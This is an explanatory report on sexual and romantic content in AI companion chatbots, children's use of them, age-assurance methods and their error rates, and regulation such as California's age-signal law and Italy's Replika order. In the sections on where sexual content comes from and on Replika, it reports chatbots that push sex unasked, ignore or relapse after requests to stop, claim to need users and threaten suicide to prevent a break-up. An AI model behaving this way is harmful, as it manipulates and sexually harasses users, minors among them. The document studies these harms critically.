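# Romantic and sexual content in AI companion chatbots: children's access, age checks and regulation

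## How companion chatbots work, who uses them, and where sexual content comes from

A companion chatbot is a program that can sustain a personal relationship with a user over many conversations. Replika, Nomi and Kindroid sell customers a friend or partner with a face and a history, while Character.AI hosts characters that its users invent and share. A general-purpose chatbot, which its maker offers for any task, can take the same role when a user asks for it. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied sixteen young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and six of them had formed it with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) distinguishes companions from general-purpose AI by their purpose, because companies design companions for attachment and not just for engagement. That definition fits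 the companion apps well enough, but it would exclude the six relationships with general-purpose chatbots in Chen and Hiniker's study.

Some companion chatbots flirt, act as a partner or write erotica. Many of their users are minors, meaning people under 18 unless a law sets another age. Italy's data protection authority ruled against Replika in February 2023, and lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Australia and China have since taken up the subject. Legal duties generally fall on the operator, the company that makes a chatbot available to users. How far an operator can meet them depends a good deal on how the product works.

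### How a reply comes about

The first chatbot, ELIZA, dates from 1966, and for decades its successors followed scripts. Developers wrote the possible replies in advance and could read every one. Today's companion chatbots run on language models, programs that have learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word.

When a user sends a message, the operator's software first assembles a long block of text. The block starts with instructions for the persona, the character that the chatbot plays. The company or a user writes these instructions, which can cover the character's name, temperament and way of talking, and may include a line stating that the character is in love with the user. Stored notes about the user come next, followed by the recent conversation and the new message. The model uses the whole block to calculate a probability for each possible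 next piece of text. The software picks one piece, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the block, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

A chatbot's persona affects even its answers to plain questions about what it is, because the program continues the text in the way its character suggests. In a November 2026 article in *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips asked several companion chatbots, "are you human?" An Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI replied that it was quite human and fond of champagne. A chatbot on another service, Nastia, replied that it was not quite human but felt alive.

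The model keeps nothing from one message to the next, so the software saves old messages, or summaries of them, looks up the passages that seem relevant and pastes them into the block of text for the next reply. Users experience this as memory. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion would bring up a small detail from days or weeks before, which made her feel that he had really remembered it. Another said that she grew fonder of her chatbot as the app kept records and adapted to her.

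Many services add further layers, such as speech software that can read replies aloud, an animated avatar that can move its lips, and an image generator that can produce photographs of the character. Replika can also project the companion into a picture of the user's room. One man in the same study tried to leave Kindroid but went back because the characters waved and moved their mouths as they talked. Each layer is a separate safety problem, because a rule that works on text does not restrict what an image generator produces.

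The model generates each reply after the user sends a message, usually within seconds, so nobody can review it before the user sees it. Because of the random element, the same message can produce an acceptable reply one time and an unacceptable one the next. There are also too many replies for people to review. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026), from a society for technology lawyers, put the number of users of one companion service, run by a company named Novi, at nearly 6.5 million a month in late 2025. If each of them sent ten messages a month, which would be very few for a companion, the service would produce 65 million replies a month.

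So an operator has to control replies in advance or automatically. It can train the model to avoid certain content, write prohibitions into the model's instructions, or run an output filter, a program that checks replies and blocks or replaces those that break a rule. These methods make bad replies less likely but don't eliminate them. Testing before release can also miss bad replies, because testers can try only a sample of the conversations users will have.

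Long conversations make the sampling harder. *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026), by the Irish online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, describes tests in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, held 180 conversations with ten systems and examined 1,800 replies. The mainstream chatbots became more likely to produce potentially harmful replies as a conversation went on, and the dedicated companions among them did worse than the general-purpose assistants. The tests were about hatred, so they don't measure how often chatbots produce sexual content. The replies probably got worse because everything the user and the chatbot have already written becomes part of the input for the next reply, so a conversation that has drifted tends to keep drifting. The same process applies to sexual content. Each test conversation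 stopped at ten prompts, so the results don't show what happens over a relationship with a companion, which can last a year.

### Romantic content, sexually explicit content and abuse material

Romantic content expresses love, courtship or partnership without sexual description. For example, a chatbot might write that it missed the user all day and hopes the two of them will always be together. Sexually explicit content describes or shows sexual acts in text, sound or images, though the exact line depends on the law or company policy. A typical example is a detailed account of two adult characters having sex. When a user and a chatbot write such a story together, turn by turn, it is usually called erotic role-play.

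Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is material that sexually depicts a child. Laws differ on whether generated images and text count. Whether material is CSAM depends on who it depicts, whereas most rules about companion chatbots depend on who is using the product. An erotic story about adults is not CSAM even if a minor receives it, though an operator may have a duty to keep such sexually explicit content from minors. An adult who generates a sexual image of a child has made CSAM wherever the law covers generated images, and an age check would not have prevented it. If a minor takes part in erotic role-play as themselves, the text may depict a child, and its legal status will depend on the country.

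Flirtation and suggestion fall between romance and explicit description, and no definition divides this range cleanly. Conversations with companion chatbots often move through it in small steps, so a filter that judges each reply alone may find nothing to block until late in the conversation.

### Three sources of sexual content

Sometimes companies design their chatbots to produce sexual content. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study chose Kindroid because it could make explicit images, which he said Replika and Nomi could not. He was then drawn to Nastia because its images could be even more explicit. In these cases sexual content is a selling point, and the company can decide to remove it.

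Sexual content sometimes comes from the user, who asks for it in a message or writes a persona whose instructions call for it. It is hard to establish how much of companion use this makes up, because it happens in private. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) instead examined what users write in public. In July 2026, Fabes searched Reddit communities devoted to companion apps, using 21 search terms weighted towards the language of attachment, and kept 5,504 posts. Three language models from different companies then classified each post, and in most cases the majority decided. The writer's own chatbot was the subject of 2,500 posts, and 970 of those were mainly about the relationship. Of these 970, 452 were mainly about companionship, 445 about romance, and 73 (7.5%) about sex or erotic role-play.

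Fabes argues that the low figure contradicts the popular view of companions as primarily sexual outlets. The figure supports that conclusion only for public discussion, as Fabes partly concedes. Some Reddit communities forbid explicit material, and people who describe their affection for a chatbot to strangers may well leave out its sexual side. The study also assigned each post a single main topic, so a post about companionship that mentioned erotic role-play in passing counted as companionship. The three models agreed with one another only moderately. The coding recorded each post's subject and emotional tone but not the writer's age, so the study provides no evidence about how minors use these products.

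The remaining source is the chatbot itself, which sometimes introduces sexual content that nobody requested. Fabes cites an earlier analysis by Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi of more than 3,300 Reddit posts about romance with AI, in which unwanted or disturbing behaviour by the chatbot was one of the main subjects. Chen and Hiniker collected first-hand accounts, including one from a 20-year-old woman who complained that her companion turned every topic towards sex, even when she had asked a practical question. She objected and argued with the chatbot, but it continued, saying that sexuality was part of its nature. A 21-year-old woman told a character on Character.AI to stop, and it apologised but then continued. Replika users had made similar complaints some years earlier.

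The relapse probably happens because an apology only adds text to the conversation. It does not change the persona instructions or the hundreds of earlier messages, which still go into every reply.

Chen and Hiniker describe this behaviour as part of a wider pattern. The chatbots in their study pressed for a more serious relationship, ended nearly every message with a question, claimed to need the user, and in one case threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up. They coin the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, to benefit the product rather than the user. One participant's experience supports a commercial explanation. She found that quarrels with her AI boyfriend used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay to make up with him.

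The study is good evidence that such things happen. Interviews lasted about an hour, and thirteen of the sixteen participants also supplied excerpts from their chats, so the researchers could read what the programs had written. The study cannot show how often such things happen, because the sample was small, some participants were recruited because they had already posted about their experiences, and participants chose which excerpts to share. It also cannot show why they happen, because several possible causes would look much the same in a chat log. The company may have instructed the chatbot to sexualise conversations, the company may have tuned the model on whatever keeps people typing, the persona instructions may describe a lover, or the model may have learned from a great deal of romantic and erotic fiction.

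The right remedy depends on where the sexual content comes from. A company can withdraw a sexual feature, and an age check can limit who may ask for erotica. But even with both measures in place, the model may turn a conversation sexual with a minor who was only looking for friendship.

### How many children use chatbots for company or romance

The best recent British figures come from a survey by Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator, of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. Ofcom ran the survey in August and September and announced the results on 24 November 2026 in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those users, 53% had used one for schoolwork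 or homework and 9% for "company or someone to talk to"; children could give more than one reason. *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, from the trade publication Telecompaper, reports that 35% of the child users used chatbots daily, and that 64% of adults used them. But it applies the 81% to ages 11 to 17, so the exact base is uncertain. If the 81% covers ages 8 to 17, about 7% of British children online had used a chatbot for company in the previous six months.

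That answer covers lonely children, children who like talking to a character from a story, and children who have a chatbot boyfriend, so it doesn't measure romance. It may also leave out teenagers who ask for advice about a break-up, since they might not describe that as seeking company.

American figures look far higher. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on media, surveyed US teenagers. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 72% had used AI companions, more than half used them regularly, and nearly one-third turned to them for social interaction or emotional connection, including romantic exploration. The 72% is not directly comparable with the British 9%, because it counts anyone who has ever used a companion, while the 9% counts chatbot users who gave company as a reason within six months. The American one-third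 also includes friendship and emotional support, so it gives only an upper limit on romantic use.

McStay (2026) argues in *Intimate Functionality* that most teenagers have used an AI companion, but that they overwhelmingly choose ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. McStay therefore thinks the British government's plan to keep under-18s away from "romantic companion" chatbots targets the lesser danger. The surveys are at least compatible with romance being a minority use, but chatbot use is so common that even a small percentage is a large number of children, and teenagers who choose ChatGPT could still be using it for romance.

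The closest figure on minors' sexual use of AI companions comes from a survey of young adults. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in the United Kingdom had interacted with an AI companion and that one in ten reported intimate or sexual interactions with one. Rates among minors could be lower because some services restrict them, but the difference may be small if age limits aren't enforced. Children do start using chatbots of some kind early. Children of the Digital Age cites research published in September 2026 by CyberSafeKids, an Irish charity, which found that 55% of the primary-school children surveyed, aged 8 to 12, used AI chatbots, as did 76% of the secondary-school children, aged 12 to 15.

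### Harm, benefit and the evidence on minors

Adults who know children well disagree about whether romantic talk with a chatbot is bad for children. Between May and August 2025, Yu and colleagues interviewed eight parents and thirteen people with a background in developmental psychology in the United States. The researchers chose eight excerpts from 253 chat logs donated by eleven Character.AI users aged 13 to 21. Each participant went through four of the excerpts, usually over two or three hours, and commented on what they found beneficial or worrying.

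Twelve participants (seven experts and five parents) found romantic interaction acceptable under certain conditions, while six (four parents and two experts) found it unacceptable for anyone under 18. The paper's counts add up to nine parents, one more than the main study included, so the split is approximate. There was strong consensus that sexually explicit content is inappropriate for all minors.

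Participants saw some benefit in romantic role-play as a form of rehearsal. They compared it to fan fiction and teenage romance novels, and thought a young person could use it to practise a difficult conversation without fear of embarrassment or of hurting anyone. Some said that, with adult guidance, a chatbot could model consent and respect. Some parents considered it safer than experimenting with real people. But they insisted that the content suit the young person's age and maturity, and that the character not be an adult paired with a teenager. Participants were much more troubled when the chatbot started or escalated the romance than when it kept to what the young person had wanted, so unrequested sexual content was among the worst cases even for the more permissive group.

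Those who rejected romantic chatbots for minors argued that the product removes what a young person most needs to learn. An agreeable chatbot never misreads the user or has a bad day, and text carries no tone of voice or facial expression. One expert observed that such a relationship gives no practice in working through conflict with a partner. Parents feared that intense private exchanges with a "safe" character would make a child less wary of a real predator who tried the same approach. Several participants pointed to replies in the excerpts that encouraged secrecy or ignored consent. Others worried that children would become dependent on the chatbot and give it time and feeling that would otherwise go to friends.

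Parents tended to judge risk by single events, such as one flirtatious message, while experts looked for patterns over time, such as hours of use each day or withdrawal from friends. An output filter that checks one reply at a time works more like the parents. It would catch an explicit sentence but miss a dependence that grows through replies that are each harmless. According to Children of the Digital Age, Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), which accompanied the November survey, also considers risks beyond individual harmful messages.

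These findings are the informed opinions of adults whom Yu and colleagues asked to judge excerpts. The study did not follow the young people who wrote the excerpts or compare them with others who had no chatbot. A sample of 21 can show the range of arguments but cannot establish what most parents think, so the two-to-one split should not be treated as a poll in policy debates. The researchers say there are few studies of young people in this field. Ofcom's survey records what children report doing but does not establish whether it harmed them.

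Research on adults is further along, but its findings are mixed. Chen and Hiniker cite work in which companions reduced loneliness, a study that found unhealthy attachments, and a randomised trial in which, for some groups, a relationship with a companion took time and energy away from other people. They call the evidence limited even for adults. Applying these results to a thirteen-year-old is guesswork, because a teenager with little experience of relationships might be more impressionable than an adult, or might drop the chatbot after a month.

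No ethics committee would let researchers assign minors to sexual conversations, so the experiment that would settle the matter can't be run. Researchers are left with long-term follow-up and the study of real chats, which are hard to obtain in full. Children of the Digital Age describes a project on young people's conversations in which the researchers could examine what the young people had typed but not the replies they received. Such records can show that a minor asked for sexual content, but not that a chatbot introduced it.

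## How age checks work and how they fail

A chatbot operator has no direct way of knowing a user's age. Age assurance is any method of establishing that age, exactly or as a range. Every method mistakes some minors for adults ("false adults") and some adults for minors ("false minors"). A false adult may get erotic role-play, while a false minor loses features or has to prove their age another way. Making a check stricter usually reduces false adults but increases false minors, so a low rate of false adults means little unless you also know the rate of false minors.

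### Self-declaration

With self-declaration, the user types a birth date or ticks a box, and nothing checks the answer. Minors can pass by entering a false date or ticking the box, and adults almost never fail unless they mistype. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) calls the ticked box inadequate for chatbots, and self-declaration does not meet the British standard of "highly effective" age assurance. It remains in use because it is cheap and collects very little data, and California has based a law on it.

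### Documents, bank accounts and phone contracts

Age verification establishes age from a document or a trusted record. In the usual document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a selfie. Software reads the birth date, looks for signs of forgery and compares the selfie with the photo on the document. A specialist company often does this work and sends the operator only the result, but that company still handles the user's name, document number, birth date and two photographs.

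A minor can pass a document check with a convincing forgery, a similar-looking older sibling's document, or the help of an adult who completes the check for them. Adults fail if they have no current document or no longer resemble the photograph. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) notes that First Nations people, newly arrived migrants and younger users are less likely to hold official identity documents. The Scheme, a British testing company, ran the trial with Australian government funding.

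A bank knows its customers' birth dates, so a user can log in to their bank and let it confirm that they are over 18. A mobile network can give a similar answer about a phone number. The chatbot's operator needs only a yes or no, though the bank or network may learn that its customer has requested an age check. But these records describe the account holder, who may not be the person using the chatbot. A child whose phone is on a parent's contract may pass as the parent. An adult may fail because they have no bank account, use a prepaid phone or are on someone else's contract.

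The Australian trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 companies, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C* concluded that age verification can work "privately, efficiently and effectively". Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, disputes this in *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released*, calling those words an aspiration that does not hold across all the methods tested.

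### Facial age estimation and the buffer threshold

Facial age estimation needs no document. The user looks into a camera, and a model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the user's age, which the service compares with a threshold. The image may go to an age-check company's server or, in some products, stay on the phone. Most of the companies in the Australian trial said they deleted the image afterwards. The check can wrongly admit a minor who looks older than they are or reject an adult who looks younger.

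No age-estimation system can tell someone a month short of 18 from someone a month past it, so operators often add a buffer. They accept only people whose estimated age is well above the legal limit and send everyone else to a second check, usually of a document.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system's errors average zero and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 3 years. The chance of passing then depends only on the gap between true age and the threshold. If someone is exactly 17 and the threshold is 18, the gap is one year, or a third of a standard deviation, and 37% of estimates fall above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 25 widens the gap to eight years, or 2.67 standard deviations, and cuts that share to 0.4%. The table extends the calculation to adults.

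| Threshold | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds sent to a second check | 25-year-olds sent to a second check | 30-year-olds sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 25% | 1% | almost none |
| 21 | 9% | 63% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 95% | 50% | 5% |

*Illustrative figures, assuming unbiased, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 years.*

A facial age estimation threshold of 25 would keep out nearly all 17-year-olds, but about 95% of 20-year-olds would need a second check. Most of them would end up showing a document anyway, so the face scan would not have helped them. This is a drawback for companion services because Autonomy's survey found them popular with young adults.

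### What NIST measured

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best public test of real systems. Companies submit algorithms, and NIST tests them on millions of official photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, including updates to August 2025. The table shows, for five of the 33 algorithms, the percentage of people at each age whom the algorithm judged to be at least 25. The photographs come from US immigration offices.

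| Algorithm | Age 14 | Age 17 | Age 20 | Boys 14–17 | Girls 14–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 10.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Regula 000 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 12.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Innovatrics 001 | 0.7% | 4.8% | 16.8% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Yoti 003 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 24.2% | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu 001 | 24.6% | 52.2% | 71.7% | 34.1% | 36.1% |

*The age columns give equal weight to twelve groups (two sexes, six regions of birth). The columns for boys and girls count everyone in the photo set, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.*

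Idemia's algorithm passed the smallest share of 17-year-olds, 1.9%, but it would have sent about 90% of 20-year-olds to a second check. The worst algorithm passed more than half of the 17-year-olds. Products described as "facial age estimation" therefore differ by a factor of 27 in the share of 17-year-olds they pass, which is the most important figure here. An operator can truthfully say it uses the method even if its check does little to keep 17-year-olds out.

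In NIST's update of 15 May 2026, an algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at a threshold of 25, at 1.7% plus or minus 1.0 percentage points, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That margin is too wide to show a real improvement on the earlier 1.9%, though Biometric Update also reports that average errors and demographic gaps are shrinking among new entries. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, points out that the ranking changes with the ages that matter, the threshold, the population and the image resolution. An operator that wants to keep out 17-year-olds should choose an algorithm by its error rate for 17-year-olds, not by its average error across all ages.

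Idemia's algorithm passed about five times as many 17-year-olds as the 0.4% in the illustrative example, although its average error on these photographs (2.6 years for people aged 18 to 24) is close to what the example assumes. One likely reason is that very large errors are more common than they would be under a bell curve. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years, an error of around 20 years would almost never happen. But face-scanning tools in the Australian trial repeatedly placed 15-year-olds in their twenties and thirties, according to RNZ's *Six months out from social media ban* (2025). Another likely reason is that an algorithm can overestimate the ages of one group and underestimate those of another, even if its errors cancel out overall.

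In Hanaoka and colleagues' figures, girls aged 14 to 17 passed the threshold of 25 more often than boys with 30 of the 33 algorithms. With Yoti's algorithm, the girls' rate was seven times higher. Pass rates also differed by region of birth. Innovatrics 001, which has one of the lower average errors, passed 17% of 17-year-old girls from East Africa, 2% of those from Eastern Europe and none of the Eastern European boys. The samples for these groups are small (the 17% has a margin of error of 4 points), but the gap is too wide to be sampling noise.

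NIST's test conditions are also easier than real life in some respects. Office photographs have even lighting and a subject who faces the camera, and Hanaoka and colleagues found that algorithms let through more minors when the photographs were poorer. They did not test make-up, disguises or other attempts to fool the camera, or live sessions in which a user who fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a user would have about an 18% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Estimates of the same face are far from independent, so the true figure should be lower, but operators still have good reason to limit retries.

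### The Australian trial: younger teenagers and skin tone

Facial age estimation is harder to rely on in countries that set limits below 18, because younger children seldom have documents for a second check. The Australian trial tested a threshold of 16, mostly on school students. Across six systems, 73% of 15-year-olds passed as 16 or older, as did 59% of 14-year-olds, 38% of 13-year-olds and 25% of children under 13. These figures exclude two other systems, which the Age Check Certification Scheme left out because they performed consistently badly.

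The 73% rate means that the systems, taken together, systematically overestimated the ages of 15-year-olds. An unbiased system with symmetrical errors would estimate fewer than half of them to be 16 or older. Under the assumptions of the illustrative example, it would do so for 43% of people aged fifteen and a half.

The same threshold also refused some people who were old enough. The trial's report gives the share of 16-year-olds wrongly refused as 13.9% in its table and 8.5% in its text, and doesn't explain the difference. The Scheme recommends a buffer of two or three years, such as requiring an estimated age of at least 21 when the limit is 18. It says false positives "tend to zero" beyond such a buffer. NIST found, however, that even with a threshold of 25, the best algorithm passed about one 17-year-old in fifty.

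NIST uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity and does not measure skin tone. The Australian testers classified skin tone on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use. The average error was 2.55 years for people with the two lightest skin types, 2.60 for the middle two and 3.01 for the two darkest. People with the two darkest types made up about a tenth of the sample. Dark skin reflects less light, so the camera captures less detail, and the photographs used to train models include too few dark-skinned people.

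The Scheme judged this gap acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", a test from American employment law, because the error for the darkest types was only 1.11 times the average. But an average error doesn't show whether dark-skinned children pass as adults more often or dark-skinned adults fail more often, which is what matters in an age check. The same report mentions more false positives among people with darker skin but doesn't give a rate. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian examined the trial's data and found lower accuracy for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background. The Scheme concedes that its Indigenous samples were too small, so its finding of no significant disparity should carry little weight for that group.

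### Age prediction

Age prediction estimates age from behaviour and account data, such as when the user is active, how long the account has existed and what the user writes about. OpenAI announced such a system for ChatGPT in September 2025. Users do not have to submit anything, because the operator already holds the data, but the operator has to analyse conversations that may be very private.

A minor can get through by writing like an adult, or by having too short a history for the software to judge. Adults may be refused if they write simply, discuss school or are online at the hours teenagers usually are. Companion chatbots make the problem worse because a user may be playing a character who sounds much older or younger than the user is, as when a 14-year-old plays a detective. NIST can't test any of this with its photographs, so outsiders depend largely on figures that operators choose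 to publish.

### California's age signal

With an age signal, a chatbot gets a user's age range from the device instead of checking age itself. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the maker of an operating system, such as Apple or Google, must ask for the main user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account on a device. The system then sends apps one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Some other American states instead require the chatbot's operator to determine users' ages.

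GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the bill's text as the legislature amended it in September 2026. A developer must request the age signal when a user downloads and launches its app. Once the developer receives the signal, the law treats it as knowing the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. If the developer has its own clear and convincing information that the user's age is different, it must use that instead. It may not prompt users to change their stated age. The state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

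The act doesn't require anyone to check the age entered at set-up. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) describes parents setting up the device for their child, and if a parent enters the true age, the signal should be more reliable than a child's own answer. But a teenager who sets up a phone alone can claim to be 25, and every app will then receive the wrong age range. Adults should rarely have trouble, except on a second-hand or family device that is still set to a child's age.

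The act does not cover a chatbot that a user opens in a web browser. The duty to request a signal arises when a user downloads and launches an app, which does not happen with a website. The browser is an app and will receive the signal, but its maker may share it only for purposes the act requires. The act also bars the website from requesting a signal unless another law requires it to.

Operators that offer both an app and a website are a partial exception. If a 15-year-old girl has used the app, the operator also knows her age range when she logs in to her account on its website. If she has only used the website, the operator receives no age signal.

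Lawmakers considered closing this gap but chose not to. Earlier drafts of the 2026 amendment, which CalMatters has published, would have sent the signal to browser makers and website operators too. According to *California AB 1043*, by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, a similar provision was removed from the original 2025 act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had argued that the extension would greatly expand a dangerous law, and it dropped its opposition to the amendment once the extension was removed.

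### The privacy objection and designs that reveal less

The stronger checks collect the information that people least want leaked. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed a breach at a company that handled its customer support. Discord estimated that the attacker might have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them in to appeal a decision about their age. *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, by the American law firm Kelley Drye, cites the breach as an example of the risk of having each site run its own age checks. Adults whom the software mistakes for minors are particularly exposed, because they have to send in the most sensitive evidence.

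Age checks on companion chatbots carry a further danger because they can link a user's legal name or face to a record of their sexual conversations. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights worries most about smaller companies, which face less scrutiny than OpenAI and have more reason to sell data. It points out that Character.AI's privacy terms allowed the company to share user data with advertising partners. The Guardian's *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban* reported that the Australian testers had found "concerning evidence" of age-check providers seeking too much personal information.

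Defenders of age checks reply that a service needs to learn only one fact about a user and can delete the rest or never receive it. Deleting the selfie immediately helps, but the user has to trust the company to do it. Running the estimate on the user's own phone is safer because the image never leaves the device, and two providers in the Australian trial did this. California's signal discloses even less, since the app receives an age range but no birth date or document, according to IEEE Standards Association's *California's Online Age Verification Bill*.

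Cryptographic proofs disclose the least about the user. A body that has already established the user's age, such as a passport office or a bank, issues a digitally signed credential that the user keeps on a phone. When a chatbot asks for proof of age, the phone performs a calculation on the credential and sends the result. The chatbot's operator can then confirm that a trusted body signed the credential and that the birth date in it is at least 18 years ago, without learning the date or the user's name. In the better designs, each proof looks different, so two websites cannot tell that they have dealt with the same person, and the issuer does not find out which sites the user visited.

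The issuer still holds the birth date, as it did before. A minor can pass by borrowing an unlocked phone or using a credential that an adult shares. Privacy makes sharing harder to detect, because a service that can't link two proofs can't tell when one credential is used a thousand times. Designers can reduce sharing, but not eliminate it, by tying the credential to one phone. Adults without an accepted document or a recent phone can't pass the check. A facial estimate can't solve this because, as the Age Check Certification Scheme notes, a probable age is not a fixed fact that an issuer could vouch for.

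These designs address the objection about breaches fairly well, but not the objection to having to prove anything before reading or writing. EFF opposes age-gating for its effects on speech and anonymity as well as privacy, and it opposes even the California act, under which nobody has to show a document.

### Shared devices, VPNs and models at home

Every method so far checks a person at one moment or describes the owner of an account or device. If the main user of a family tablet is an adult, the signal gives an adult's age range even when a younger brother picks it up. California's act expressly excludes liability that arises this way. A child is also treated as an adult when using a chatbot account that a parent verified months ago and left logged in. An operator could repeat the check, but that annoys adults and, if it uses documents or faces, creates more data to protect.

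A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server somewhere else, so the user appears to be in the server's location. This defeats an age check that applies only to visitors from one state or country, but not one that applies to every account worldwide. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) describes research finding that after Louisiana and other American states required age checks on pornographic websites, some users took up VPNs and others moved to sites that ignored the law. In the United Kingdom, non-compliant sites also had large increases in British visitors in the month after enforcement began in July 2025. Those figures don't show how many children moved, because they count visitors of all ages, and many were probably adults who didn't want to show a document.

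The article expects the same with chatbots, where the alternatives include foreign services beyond a regulator's reach and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained file for anyone to download and run on their own computer. Someone who runs a model this way has no account, and no operator can check their age, filter replies or keep a log. The developer can't recall a copy or see how someone uses it. Running a model at home takes some technical skill and, for the better ones, an expensive computer, which probably puts off most younger children. But Tech Policy Press notes that such models are improving rapidly, and once one is on a home computer, parents are almost the only people who can restrict a child's use of it.

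## Replika and the Italian data protection authority

In early February 2023, Replika collected new users' names, email addresses and genders, but not their ages. It also sold sexual chat. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked the app that month under data protection law and fined its operator in 2025.

### Sexual chat for sale, and complaints about it

Luka, a San Francisco company, presented Replika as an aid to emotional well-being that could ease anxiety and stress. Users could set up their companion as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. According to Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns*, the paid subscription added voice calls, avatars and sexting. In late 2022, some users complained that even the free version made unwanted sexual comments.

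In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) searched for complaints of sexual harassment in 154,315 English-language Google Play reviews of Replika, dating from September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and kept those that a program classed as negative, which left 35,105. Two people sorted 500 of these by hand, looking for unwelcome sexual behaviour that made the reviewer feel offended, humiliated or intimidated, and agreed almost perfectly. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo then applied the same definition to the whole set and flagged 1,040 reviews. The researchers checked each of those, rejected 240 and analysed the remaining 800.

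In 177 of the 800 reviews (22.1%), users complained that the chatbot persisted, typically after they had objected. Another 106 (13.2%) concerned photographs that the chatbot sent or requested, and 85 (10.6%) concerned failed safeguards, such as Replika ignoring a command to stop or the type of relationship the user had chosen. In a further 93 (11.6%), users described sexual enticement as a marketing scheme, which is plausible because Replika sold sexual chat as an upgrade.

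The 800 reviews are about 0.5% of the original collection, but that isn't the share of users who received unwanted advances. Most users never write a review, and those who do may be unusually angry or pleased. The method probably also missed some complaints, because the researchers checked by hand only the reviews the model had flagged, and the length limit removed some of the most detailed accounts.

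Inappropriate behaviour towards minors was one of the reviewers' main concerns. Google Play doesn't show reviewers' ages, so researchers can identify minors only when reviewers mention their age, and will probably undercount them.

*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) covers more than Replika. The researchers searched 1.38 million posts from 60 Reddit communities, written between March 2017 and August 2025, using word patterns to find those in which people described their own romantic or sexual relationship with a chatbot. Software grouped these posts by topic, and the researchers checked the groups. Of the posts, 665 (20.2%) described risky or unwanted behaviour. That percentage fits a total of 3,292 posts, but the paper's abstract gives 3,383. The difference may come from a discarded topic, since the researchers began with 29 topics and ended with 28.

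The way the posts were selected may have inflated the figure of one in five. To find their word patterns, Chang and colleagues began with posts containing phrases typical of four relationship stages, two of which were conflict and break-up. Their strict filter also set aside 10,540 posts with weaker signs of a relationship. Together, the two studies are good evidence that unwanted advances were a recurring problem over several years, but neither measures how likely a child was to encounter one.

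### The order of February 2023

The Garante acted after journalists published tests of Replika. In *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), it found that the app did not check age at registration or block users who said they were underage. It also noted app-store reviews in which users complained of sexually inappropriate content. Both main app stores rated Replika for ages 17 and over, but Luka's terms barred only children under 13 and allowed older minors to use the app with a parent's permission.

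The order was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The GDPR covers almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person, including storing a message or using it to produce a reply. For each use, the company needs one of six legal grounds, which include the person's consent, the performance of a contract and the company's legitimate interest. The company must also tell people which ground it relies on.

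Luka's privacy policy did not make clear its legal ground for processing users' data. The Garante reasoned that the ground could not be a contract, at least for minors, because they lack the legal capacity in Italy to make a contract that hands over so much personal data. It ordered Luka to immediately stop processing the data of everyone in Italy. Since a chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, Luka had to shut the service there. Adults lost access too, because Luka could not tell them from minors without an age check.

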